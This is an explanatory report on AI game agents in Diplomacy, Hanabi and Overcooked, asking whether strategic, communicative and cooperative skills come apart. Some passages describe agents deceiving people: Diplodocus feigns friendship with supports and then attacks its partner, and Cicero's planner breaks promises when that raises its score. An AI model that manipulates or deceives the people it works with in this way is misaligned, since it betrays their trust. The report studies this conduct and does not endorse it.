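# Can AI agents be strong at strategy and weak at communication? The evidence from games

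## The question and the game it is asked about

Cicero is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. In December 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reported that Cicero had scored more than double the average of its human opponents in an online league. Some of the press credited this success to Cicero's skill at communication. The Washington Post called the model "adept at negotiation and trickery".

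*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested that reading in 24 further games. Two to four people played in each game, with copies of Cicero in the other seats, and the people knew beforehand that they would face a machine. By the end, they could usually tell which players were machines. Cicero won 20 of the games even though it was not very good at persuading people, who followed its suggestions only about half as often as they followed one another's.

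Two of these findings are weaker than they look. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Its result is clearly better than that, but by less than the count alone suggests. The paper measures detection with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a player identifies more of the machines and wrongly accuses fewer humans. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. But roughly four of each person's six opponents were Cicero, so on the usual definition, someone who accused all six would score about 0.8. The persuasion gap doesn't have this problem, and it is the finding that most needs explaining.

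Choosing good moves and winning people over may be separate abilities, and Cicero may have only the first. Other possible explanations are that persuasion is harder, that nobody trained Cicero to do it, or that a good tactician can do well enough in Diplomacy without it.

### Strategy, communication, cooperation

Strategic competence is skill at choosing moves that improve one's own result, given the rules and what others are likely to do. Ataraxos, an AI system that plays Stratego, is a pure example because this two-player board game has hidden pieces but no negotiation. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to one, with four draws.

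Communicative competence includes both speaking and listening. Speaking well means using messages to inform, persuade, mislead or reassure others, as when England talks Germany into sending a fleet to Sweden that it had meant to send to the North Sea. Listening well means drawing the right conclusions from what others write, as when Germany works out that England's offer is a trick and stays at home. An agent could plausibly have one skill without the other, and write charming messages while believing every lie it receives. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) notes that psycholinguists likewise treat comprehension and production as distinct but coupled systems.

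Cooperative competence is skill at reaching and keeping joint gains with partners one did not choose or train with, and it includes being trusted by them. *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) describes a typical case in which Germany and Russia agree to keep their units out of the provinces along their common border. Both keep the agreement, which frees each to fight elsewhere. Cooperative competence takes some strategy and some communication, but it isn't simply the sum of the two, because a brilliant liar may persuade everyone once and have no partners left by the middle of the game.

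### How Diplomacy works

Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. The players represent Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey in the years before the First World War. They draw lots for the countries, which is the only element of chance in the game (Wizards of the Coast, *Diplomacy Rules*, 2008).

The map has 34 provinces called supply centres. Russia starts with four and every other country with three, which leaves the other 12 unowned. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and after the Fall turn players count their centres and add or remove units to match. A player who holds 18 centres wins, but the surviving players can also agree to share a draw.

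Players begin every turn by talking privately in twos and threes, or by exchanging private messages online. They may say anything they like, and nothing they say is binding. Players then secretly write an order for each of their units, and all reveal their orders at once. A player therefore learns whether an ally kept a promise only when it is too late to respond that turn.

The rule on support gives players a reason to talk. All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. For the attack to succeed, a second unit next to the target has to give up its own move and add its strength to the attack. This second unit may belong to another player.

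Suppose a Russian fleet occupies Sweden, which is a supply centre. Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the water beside Sweden, and England has one in Norway, which also borders Sweden. England promises to support the German fleet into Sweden. (The promise comes from an example in Wongkamjan and colleagues; the Russian fleet is added here so that the attack needs support.) Germany orders the attack and Russia orders its fleet to hold, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the order England actually wrote.

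| England's order to its fleet in Norway | Strength of attack | Strength of defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the German fleet into Sweden | 2 | 1 | Germany takes Sweden and the Russian fleet must retreat or disband |
| Hold in Norway | 1 | 1 | Nothing moves |
| Support the Russian fleet in Sweden | 1 | 2 | Nothing moves |

Germany's order is the same in every row. If this is a Fall turn and England keeps its word, Germany gains a centre and Russia loses one. If England breaks its word, Germany has wasted a turn and made an enemy of Russia. However well Germany reads the board, it can't tell from the board alone which row it is in. It has to judge whether England will keep its word, and if England is honest, it has to convince Germany that it will.

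Only one player can win, but Calhamer explains why England might still help another power. Two powers will usually defeat one, and two neighbours who agree on how to divide the unclaimed centres grow faster than two who fight over them. The rules allow players to break alliances, but alliances are still worth making because they may hold, and a player without any invites attack. Calhamer also warns against driving too hard a bargain, because the other side won't keep to it. Bakhtin and colleagues contrast Diplomacy with chess, Go and poker, where the players' interests are opposed and communication has no value.

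In full-press Diplomacy, players can freely send each other private messages. No-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, has the same rules for units but bans messages, so players have to guess each other's intentions from the moves alone. The two versions are useful to compare because no-press requires far less communication.

### What a lopsided agent can show

Neuropsychologists have long had to infer the structure behind uneven abilities. They call it a dissociation when someone does well on one task and badly on another. Davies's *Double Dissociation* traces the main caution about such inferences to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who argued in 1955 that a one-way dissociation might mean only that one function is more vulnerable to damage than the other. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice later gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would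 infer from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

The same objection applies to Cicero on its own, because persuading a wary human to change plans may be harder than outmanoeuvring that human on the board. Another possible explanation is that an agent was never trained in persuasion. This has no real counterpart in the clinic, where neuropsychologists assume that a patient had the normal set of abilities before the injury.

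A second case with the opposite pattern can count against a theory that explains the first, as Davies shows with two memory patients. HM could repeat back a string of digits normally but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which everything passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term storage, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more. But another patient, KF, could barely hold two digits in mind and still learned new word pairs at a normal rate, which should have been impossible under that theory.

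In games, useful persuasion may require good strategy plus something extra, because a player who can't tell a good move from a bad one doesn't know what to ask for. Cicero, which chooses moves well but persuades poorly, is compatible with this idea. An agent that persuaded people well but played badly would be evidence against it.

Shallice's point was that two agents show opposite patterns only if their scores cross, so that agent A beats agent B at strategy and B beats A at communication. Suppose instead that A scores 80 on strategy and 50 on communication, while B scores 20 on strategy and 40 on communication. A does better on strategy than on communication and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both. A single underlying ability could produce all four scores if strategy scores rise faster with it than communication scores do.

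*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that one kind of single-cause explanation fails when agent A has the higher strategy score and agent B has the higher communication score. If a single quantity *p* determined both scores, and neither score ever fell as *p* rose, then A's higher strategy score would mean that A had more *p* than B, while B's higher communication score would mean that B had more *p* than A, which is a contradiction. The proof requires both agents to take the same two tests. A persuasion rate from Diplomacy and one from a trial about political opinions are not on a common scale.

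A person can be good at one skill and bad at another even when the two usually go together. Among 30 patients with damage to one language pathway, *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* finds a correlation of 0.73 between naming pictures and repeating words. Yet one patient named 95% of the pictures correctly and repeated only 60% of the words, and another named 28% and repeated every word. So a strong correlation between strategy and communication across many AI models would not rule out a particular model being good at one and bad at the other. But in a large enough group, some mismatches like these will appear by chance. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues criticize researchers for often declaring double dissociations, in which two patients show opposite patterns, by judging scores "high" or "low" by eye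 without calculating how probable such a result was.

Even a solid double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Concluding that people digest the two foods with separate systems would be a mistake, because nearly all the machinery is shared and the difference lies in some small chemical step. Davies seems right that a double dissociation supports separate components as the best available explanation, and that a better one may turn up.

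With AI agents the inference is weaker still. Neuropsychologists assume that all healthy minds share one basic layout and that injury only removes parts of it. Cicero and a chatbot were not produced by removing parts from the same system. If one were better at strategy and the other at communication, that would be good evidence that an agent can have one skill without the other, but not much evidence about how either system is organised inside. Removing a part from one agent and testing which abilities remain is closer to the clinical method.

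### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*Are the skills separate in how the system is built?* Cicero is designed to keep them partly separate, with one module that plans moves and another that writes messages based on the plan. A single language model has no such visible division, so researchers have to look for one. The findings so far are mixed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging selected parts of a model isolates circuits for distinct language functions, but that the resulting deficits are highly entangled. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model can handle the form of language with different internal mechanisms from those it uses to carry out tasks. Neither result is about persuasion or strategy in games.

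Whether strategy and communication are separate in a system's performance depends on how it scores at each. Its architecture doesn't settle the question, because an agent with two modules can be good at both or bad at both, and a single network can be better at one than the other.

*Are they separate in what it takes to win?* The answer depends on the game and the opponents as much as on the agent. In another of Chater's examples, an injured right hand stops someone from writing on a blackboard but not from picking fruit, because a fruit picker can use the left. An agent with excellent moves may likewise be able to rely on them when its talk fails. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero did about as well against copies of itself when its messages were restricted or scrambled, which suggests that it could rely on its moves against those opponents. This doesn't show that a weaker tactician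 could do without talk, or that talk is worthless against people.

The meaning of "better than humans" depends on which humans are compared. The 2022 paper compares Cicero's league results with the average of its 82 opponents. In a harder comparison with experienced players, the same paper ranks Cicero second among the 19 participants who played five or more league games. The people in the 2024 games came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours, so most were probably hobbyists with some experience, although the 2024 paper doesn't break them down by skill.

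Top players are the hardest standard for Cicero to meet, and its performance against them is the least well measured. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that Cicero also beat some top players. They describe its messages as transactional, in contrast to the alliance building of the best humans, but their persuasion rate pools all the human players and so doesn't compare Cicero with the best ones separately. There is also expert testimony in Cicero's favor. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects professional players' impressions of Meta's agents, a player named Zijlstra credits Cicero with learning to exploit features of the communication phase. A Markus Zijlstra co-wrote the 2022 Cicero paper, so this is probably an insider's view as well as an expert's.

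## Why a strategy that beats copies of itself can fail with people

Self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself, has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. There are mathematical grounds for expecting this when two players have opposed interests. Those grounds don't apply when players can gain by cooperating, as they can in Diplomacy even when they aren't allowed to communicate.

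### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more. If the game favors neither side, a player using this strategy won't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that sound self-play methods converge on such a strategy given enough computing power and memory. So an agent can in principle become unbeatable on average without ever playing against a human.

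Talk is useless in these games for the same reason. A message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, so the speaker wouldn't send it, and a listener who knows this ignores every message.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show that an agent that overestimates a human can score more than it expected when they compete, but less when they cooperate. In the competitive game, the agent assumes the human will play well and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent again assumes good play and picks the branch where the pair can earn 8. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1.

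This failure can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two cooks have to walk around a ring-shaped kitchen counter. They score 10 if they go the same way around, and 0 if they go opposite ways and collide.

| | Human goes clockwise | Human goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

An agent that trains with copies of itself will settle on one direction more or less by accident. If it settles on clockwise, two copies score 10 every time, the most the game allows, so further training cannot raise their score. With a person who always goes anticlockwise, the same agent scores 0 every time. It could not have worked out from the rules which way that person goes. Choosing at random would average 5 with anybody, but if the agent had known that 80% of people go anticlockwise, it could have gone anticlockwise too and averaged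 8 with strangers.

The guarantee also fails when there are more than two players. Diplomacy is a zero-sum game because the total score is fixed, but two of its seven players can still gain together at the expense of a third. To do that, they have to agree on whom to attack, which unit attacks and which one supports it. A support order that doesn't match the attack is wasted, so a plan works only if both players follow the same one.

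### When talk can carry information

One sentence would solve the kitchen problem, as long as both cooks speak the same language. A cook who says "clockwise" has no reason to lie, so the other has good reason to believe it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds nobody. Communication is harder when the speaker and the listener want similar but not identical things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses that case.

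In their model, a speaker knows something and a listener acts on what the speaker says. In Diplomacy, suppose England knows how serious a threat Russia poses to Germany, as a number *m* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Germany knows only the range. Germany chooses a level of defence *y* and loses (*y* − *m*)², so it wants *y* to equal *m*. England wants *y* to be slightly higher than *m*, because this keeps Russia busy. England loses (*y* − *m* − *b*)², where *b* is England's bias.

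Exact reports can't work here because if Germany believed England's number, England would inflate it, and Germany would learn to stop believing it. Rough reports can work because England could exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may raise Germany's defence above the level England wants. In equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone, England reveals only which of several intervals *m* lies in, and Germany sets its defence to the midpoint of that interval.

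The bias limits the number of intervals. When *m* falls exactly on the border between two intervals, England must be indifferent between the two reports, so its preferred defence, the border plus *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Across *N* intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must be less than 1, because the whole range has length 1 and the first interval needs some of it.

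With *b* = 1/20, three intervals fit because they take up 0.6, but four would take up 1.2. England can therefore send three distinguishable messages, "low" for threats up to about 0.13, "medium" up to about 0.47, and "high" above that. Germany responds with defences of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Suppose the true threat is 0.10 and England would like a defence of 0.15. England truthfully says "low", because the resulting defence of 0.07 is closer to what it wants than the 0.30 it would get by saying "medium". If *b* is 1/4 or more, even two intervals don't fit, and England's messages carry no information. If *b* is zero, England can report the exact threat.

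So rivals who are partly allies can inform each other, but only imprecisely, and less precisely as their interests diverge. In Diplomacy, how well their interests align can change from turn to turn, since a neighbour who is useful in spring may be worth attacking in fall. Informative talk is also never guaranteed, because the same model always has another equilibrium in which Germany ignores every message and England, knowing this, sends anything.

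Real Diplomacy differs from the model in ways that can encourage or discourage honesty. A player who lies in one game year has to deal with the same people in the next, which gives them a reason to be honest that a single conversation doesn't. But players bargain in private, so they can tell each neighbour a different story. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extend the model to two listeners and find that a speaker who can inform both privately can also inform them publicly, but that public talk sometimes works when private talk can't. Speaking publicly can keep a speaker honest because an exaggeration that helps with one listener may do harm with the other.

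### Diplomacy without messages

In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot talk to each other but must still fit in with other people's plans, so it is a good test of whether strong self-play is enough for playing well with people. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without using any human games.

The researchers first tried the method on a two-player version, in which France fights Austria on the usual map. Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before 26 official games. DORA took 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck, and won all 13 games in which it played Austria. Even so, it fell well short of the theoretical guarantee. A program that the researchers trained only to beat DORA won more than 85% of its games against it.

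The results look quite different with seven players. A player's score is its share of the whole game, so an agent that does as well as its six opponents gets one seventh, or 14.3%. In most tests, one agent played against six copies of another. The opponents included SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, and a second DORA from a separate training run.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
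|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

It makes no sense to ask which of DORA and SearchBot is stronger overall. Among six SearchBots, a seventh SearchBot would get 14.3% by symmetry and DORA gets 11.0%. Among six DORAs, a seventh DORA would get 14.3% and SearchBot gets 1.1%. The order of the two agents reverses with the company, so no single quantity of "strength" can account for both results. (The first gap is only a little over two standard errors, but the second is enormous.)

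The same method produced both DORAs from different random seeds, yet each does badly among copies of the other. Weak tactics probably don't explain this. The two seem to have learned incompatible habits, like cooks who circle the counter in opposite directions. This couldn't happen in a two-player zero-sum game if both agents had found the guaranteed strategy, because each would still get its guaranteed result against the other.

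SearchBot is a stand-in for people, and DORA did not play humans in seven-player games until the tournament in the 2022 paper. There it averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants with at least five games. That result can fairly be called poor for an agent whose two-player version had beaten champions, but it was close to an equal share, which is about 14%. Three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which agent they were looking at. They criticized it for starting fights with several neighbours at once, and one thought it failed to allow for human vindictiveness. They also criticized its bad openings and careless defence, so not all of DORA's trouble with people came from a failure to cooperate.

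### Keeping the agent close to human play

Diplodocus, which the 2022 paper introduced, adds knowledge of how people play to the same general method. Its planner maximises expected score minus a penalty for departing from an anchor policy. The anchor policy is a model of how humans usually play, learned from records of their games. A number called λ sets the size of the penalty. Cicero's planner uses a related penalty.

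Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once, and that B would earn one percentage point more of the final score. With λ at 0.1, the planner's formula gives B a probability of 11%, barely above the human rate. At 0.01 the probability is 23%, and at 0.0001 it is practically 100%. Diplodocus uses a mixture of high and low values to predict what everyone is likely to do, so it predicts that the others will play roughly like people. After the opening turn, it picks its own move with the lowest value, which lets it depart further from human play when another move would score better.

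Starting from human data is not enough to make an agent play well with people. Bakhtin and colleagues compared several Diplomacy agents with the same neural network architecture in games against a mixed population of bots, most of them human-like. DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, scored 13%. An agent that started from human play and then trained by self-play without constraint scored 15%, because its habits drifted away from human ones. The two versions of Diplodocus, which were penalized for departing from human play throughout training, scored 28% and 29%.

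They then entered four agents, including both versions of Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans. All were anonymous, and the humans knew that one player was a machine but not which one. The two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, are named for how tightly training tied them to human play. Among participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first in the ratings with an average score of 27%, a human who averaged 25% over 13 games ranked second, and Diplodocus-Low ranked third with 26%. The researchers acknowledge that the error margins are too wide to show that either version beats the best humans. Both versions scored clearly higher than DORA, which averaged 13%.

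A third agent, BRBot, learned to respond as well as possible to a model of human play. It scored 23%, which was not clearly different from Diplodocus's result in the tournament. Yet the expert reviewers thought it cooperated badly. It signaled friendship to everyone, supporting units that didn't need it and even inviting other players into its own territory. One expert remarked that telling every power you want to work with it amounts to telling them nothing. This is close to the equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, even though the game had no messages.

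All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed when they judged its cooperation separately. One rated the cooperation of Diplodocus-High, the tournament winner, as low, another called it very strong in one game and self-defeating in others, and the third rated it good. The expert who rated it low added that the agent's self-reliant style suits many great no-press players but "will not hold up in press games".

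In *AI Finds A Way*, the expert player Markus Zijlstra describes receiving the signals. Zijlstra was playing Austria and Diplodocus was playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early, which players of no-press Diplomacy often regard as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support stationary Austrian units. These support orders had no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra took them to mean that Italy wanted to work together. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

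Diplodocus can't use words, but it still got an experienced human to change plans. That is communicative competence as this report uses the term, at least on the speaking side. Diplodocus may not have planned to deceive anyone. It searches only one turn ahead and relies on a learned estimate of what each resulting position is worth. It could have learned in training that friendly-looking support tends to lead to good positions and that an exposed neighbour is worth attacking, then acted on these lessons in successive turns. One of the expert reviewers had noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. The result for Austria was the same either way, and we can't tell from a single recollection whether Diplodocus planned the deception.

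Zijlstra's other example is Diplodocus's tendency to play Germany as a naval power. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan depends on France not attacking. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they saw no threat in a Germany full of fleets. Zijlstra thinks experienced players could raise their average by copying the plan, but finds it too risky. The plan is good only because of how people tend to play, which an agent trained purely against itself cannot learn.

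### Partners who share one score

In Diplomacy, it is hard to separate a failure to cooperate from the rivalry between players. Two other games remove the rivalry. One is Hanabi, a card game in which the players build a shared set of piles and can score at most 25 points together. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A hint can only point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and the number of hints is limited. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

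Agents trained by self-play develop their own codes. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. A new partner would have no way to guess this. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

Researchers then designed a training method, Other-Play, to discourage arbitrary codes. The resulting agent played well with machines, averaging about 24 points with itself and 22.5 with agents from other training runs, but it averaged only 15.8 with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, collects these figures from published results, and the test conditions differed. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative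 AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of humans on a popular website. That average is an unreliable benchmark because people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible.

In a 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on human conventions. The participants didn't know which was which. Team scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though 29 people are too few to prove that the agents were equally good. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot, favoring it on every question about trust, understanding, reliability and skill when they compared the two directly.

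Three participants scored 24 with Other-Play, one point short of perfect, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Novices rated the two agents about the same, and it was mainly experienced players who disliked Other-Play. One person complained that the agent threw away information they had given it.

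The preference for hand-written rules was not general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight kinds of agent, and SmartBot and Other-Play got similar ratings. The paper wrongly presents this as agreement with the 2021 result. The results probably differ because the new study drew mostly on a general pool of volunteers, and novices hadn't minded Other-Play in 2021 either. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that starts from what a hint literally establishes and avoids private codes.

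The 2025 study also found that a team's score was a poor guide to how much people trusted their partner. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, the correlation between the team's score and people's ratings of their partner was only 0.20. An agent's average score with unfamiliar machine partners had no significant correlation with the ratings. Other-Play and another learned agent, Any-Play, did best with unfamiliar machines, but people rated both low. The off-belief agents did worse with the machines and better with the people. Visible mistakes seem to be part of the reason. Participants could press a button to mark questionable moves, and of the agents' card plays that they marked, 43% were of cards that the agent could have known were unplayable.

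In Overcooked, two cooks carry onions to a pot and deliver the soup. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play, one with a population of varied agents, and one with a simple model of human behaviour learned from about eight recorded games between people in each kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one of the agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model outperformed the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two.

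One of the five kitchens was a ring, and play there matched the 2×2 example. The self-play agents usually expected movement in one particular direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which is probably why the gap was smaller with them than with a simulated human. An agent's results with people therefore depend partly on how well the people adapt to it.

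An agent has to learn what its partner wants as well as which conventions they follow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human who wants to make tomato soup. The agent had practised with many kinds of partners, but they all wanted the most profitable soup, and it kept adding onions until the order was worthless.

Agents have since become much better at this. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people scored higher in the ring kitchen with one new agent than the average score with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In a test with 40 people in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an agent trained with varied, imperfect partners scored better than rival methods and bumped into people less. However, the skill can be limited to familiar kitchens.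 *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested agents in 100 kitchens they had not seen in training. Agents trained in only one kitchen failed there, even with machine partners. An agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens coped, and it also did better than the older methods with people in two standard kitchens.

Hanabi has proved harder. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still call smooth coordination with humans an open problem, and offer simulated human partners as a cheaper way to measure it. Language models may do better, since they can read about conventions instead of having to discover them. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has models such as GPT-6 Astra write programs that play Hanabi and Overcooked, and some of these programs follow a published set of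 Hanabi conventions. Pairing programs from different models still only tests machines with machines, and *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a series of earlier studies in which such results failed to predict cooperation with people.

### Whether cooperation is a third ability

An agent can clearly have strategic competence without cooperative competence. The two DORAs are the clearest example, because neither came out of training weaker than the other and they still couldn't play together. Overcooked shows that agents can also have cooperative competence without language. In performance, then, cooperative competence is distinct from both strategic competence and language.

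One objection is that strategy, as defined here, already includes judging what others are likely to do. On that view, DORA was a bad strategist among humans, and Diplodocus was a better one because it had a better model of them. The objection is right about much of the evidence. In the ring kitchen, an agent needs a fact about people, and once it has that fact, ordinary planning is enough. Much of what looks like a talent for cooperation in these experiments is information that self-play never supplied. The skill also often failed to carry over to a new kitchen, which fits this view because a general ability should transfer better.

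But the objection doesn't cover trust. The people who scored 24 with Other-Play would still have preferred the other partner, even though Other-Play was helping them win. Diplodocus predicted humans well enough to win a tournament, and it used Austria's goodwill to set up an attack. Knowing what people will do helps an agent both cooperate with them and exploit them, and a good score among humans doesn't show which it did. So cooperative competence needs to be measured separately, for example by whether partners keep working with the agent and whether both sides gain. There isn't yet good evidence, though, that cooperative competence is a separate ability in any of these systems.

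## How Cicero connects planning with conversation

Cicero uses a planner closely related to that of Diplodocus and adds conversation in ordinary English. Several earlier Diplomacy programs instead negotiated in a restricted code, which Wongkamjan and colleagues describe as a structured syntax for actions such as creating alliances and suggesting moves. Meta's researchers had 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net to train Cicero. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, totaling 12.9 million messages.

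Cicero uses separate networks for different parts of the work. One language model writes the messages. It has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on internet text and then on Diplomacy messages. Another language model uses the messages to predict which moves people will make. A third network estimates how good each position is for each player, without using the messages.

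### Predicting what the others will do

Suppose Cicero is playing Germany, and England has promised to support the German fleet into Sweden. Cicero first forecasts England's orders using the model that reads messages, which predicts what people usually do given the board, the recent moves and Cicero's conversations. This prediction is the anchor policy. Diplodocus had an anchor policy too, but Cicero's also depends on the players' messages.

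Imitation alone would make Cicero easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the imitation model plays England. At first, the model assigns a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer that army in Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to send it there. England never agreed to this, but the model now assigns 85% to Belgium. In human games, people write such thanks when there is an agreement, so the model has learned that the thanks predict the move.

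The planner corrects for this by considering what each player stands to gain. It is called piKL, and Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it for Diplomacy without messages. It assumes that each player chooses probabilities π(*a*) for the available moves *a* so as to maximise

expected value − λ × divergence from the anchor policy.

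The expected value is the sum of π(*a*)*Q*(*a*), where *Q*(*a*) is the share of the final score that the player can expect after move *a*. The divergence is the sum of π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)), where τ(*a*) is the anchor's probability for the move. It is zero if the player behaves exactly as the anchor predicts and grows as the player departs from those predictions.

At the maximum, the player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. This requires *Q*(*a*) − λ ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) to be the same for every move, and rearranging gives

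π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

A move's weight is its anchor probability multiplied by e raised to the move's value divided by λ. Suppose that after England's promise, the anchor gives a 0.9 probability that England supports Germany and a 0.1 probability that it attacks. England's expected share of the final score is 0.30 if it supports Germany and 0.40 if it attacks. With λ at 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e³ ≈ 18.1 for support and 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.5 for attack, so the forecast probability of support is 77%. With λ at 0.02, the difference in value has five times the effect on the exponent, and the probability of support falls to 6%.

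England's promise enters this calculation only through the anchor. If the anchor was evenly split before England wrote, the forecasts change as follows.

| λ | Forecast of support before the promise (anchor 50%) | Forecast of support after the promise (anchor 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 77% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 6% |
| Average over Cicero's six values | 12% | 31% |

The last row is an average because Cicero, like Diplodocus, predicts players with a mixture of λ values. Cicero uses six, between 0.001 and 0.3. In their paper on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues interpret such values as different types of player. The row leaves out some adjustments, such as a larger λ when the position's value is very uncertain. Cicero discounts England's promise because England would gain by breaking it. It has no separate lie detector during play, and it would give more weight to the same words from a player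 with nothing to gain by lying.

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than a planner with no penalty.

In a real turn the values change, because what England gains from attacking depends on what Germany does. Cicero therefore repeats the calculation 256 times for each opponent, updating each side's forecast in response to the other's. It does this separately for each pair because conversations are private. If Italy and Austria have a secret agreement, a forecast in which France reacts to it would be wrong. Cicero then combines the six forecasts, giving more weight to combinations of moves that players tend to coordinate.

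Finally, Cicero chooses its own orders by maximising expected value plus λ ln τ(*a*), with λ at only 0.003. Suppose the conversation has made people in Cicero's position nine times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. Cicero will still break it if that raises its expected score by more than 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.7 percentage points. Its promises therefore affect its moves mainly when the options have nearly equal expected value.

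### Turning a plan into a message

The planner passes its results to the message writer as an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero's half of the intent is the set of orders it currently plans to submit. For the partner's half, Cicero considers only moves that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely move, both in the planner's forecast and in a model of what people would discuss at that point. It then picks the one that would help Cicero most. As Germany, it might ask England to support a move into Sweden, which is plausible and useful, but it wouldn't normally ask England to abandon its home centres, which is useful but implausible.

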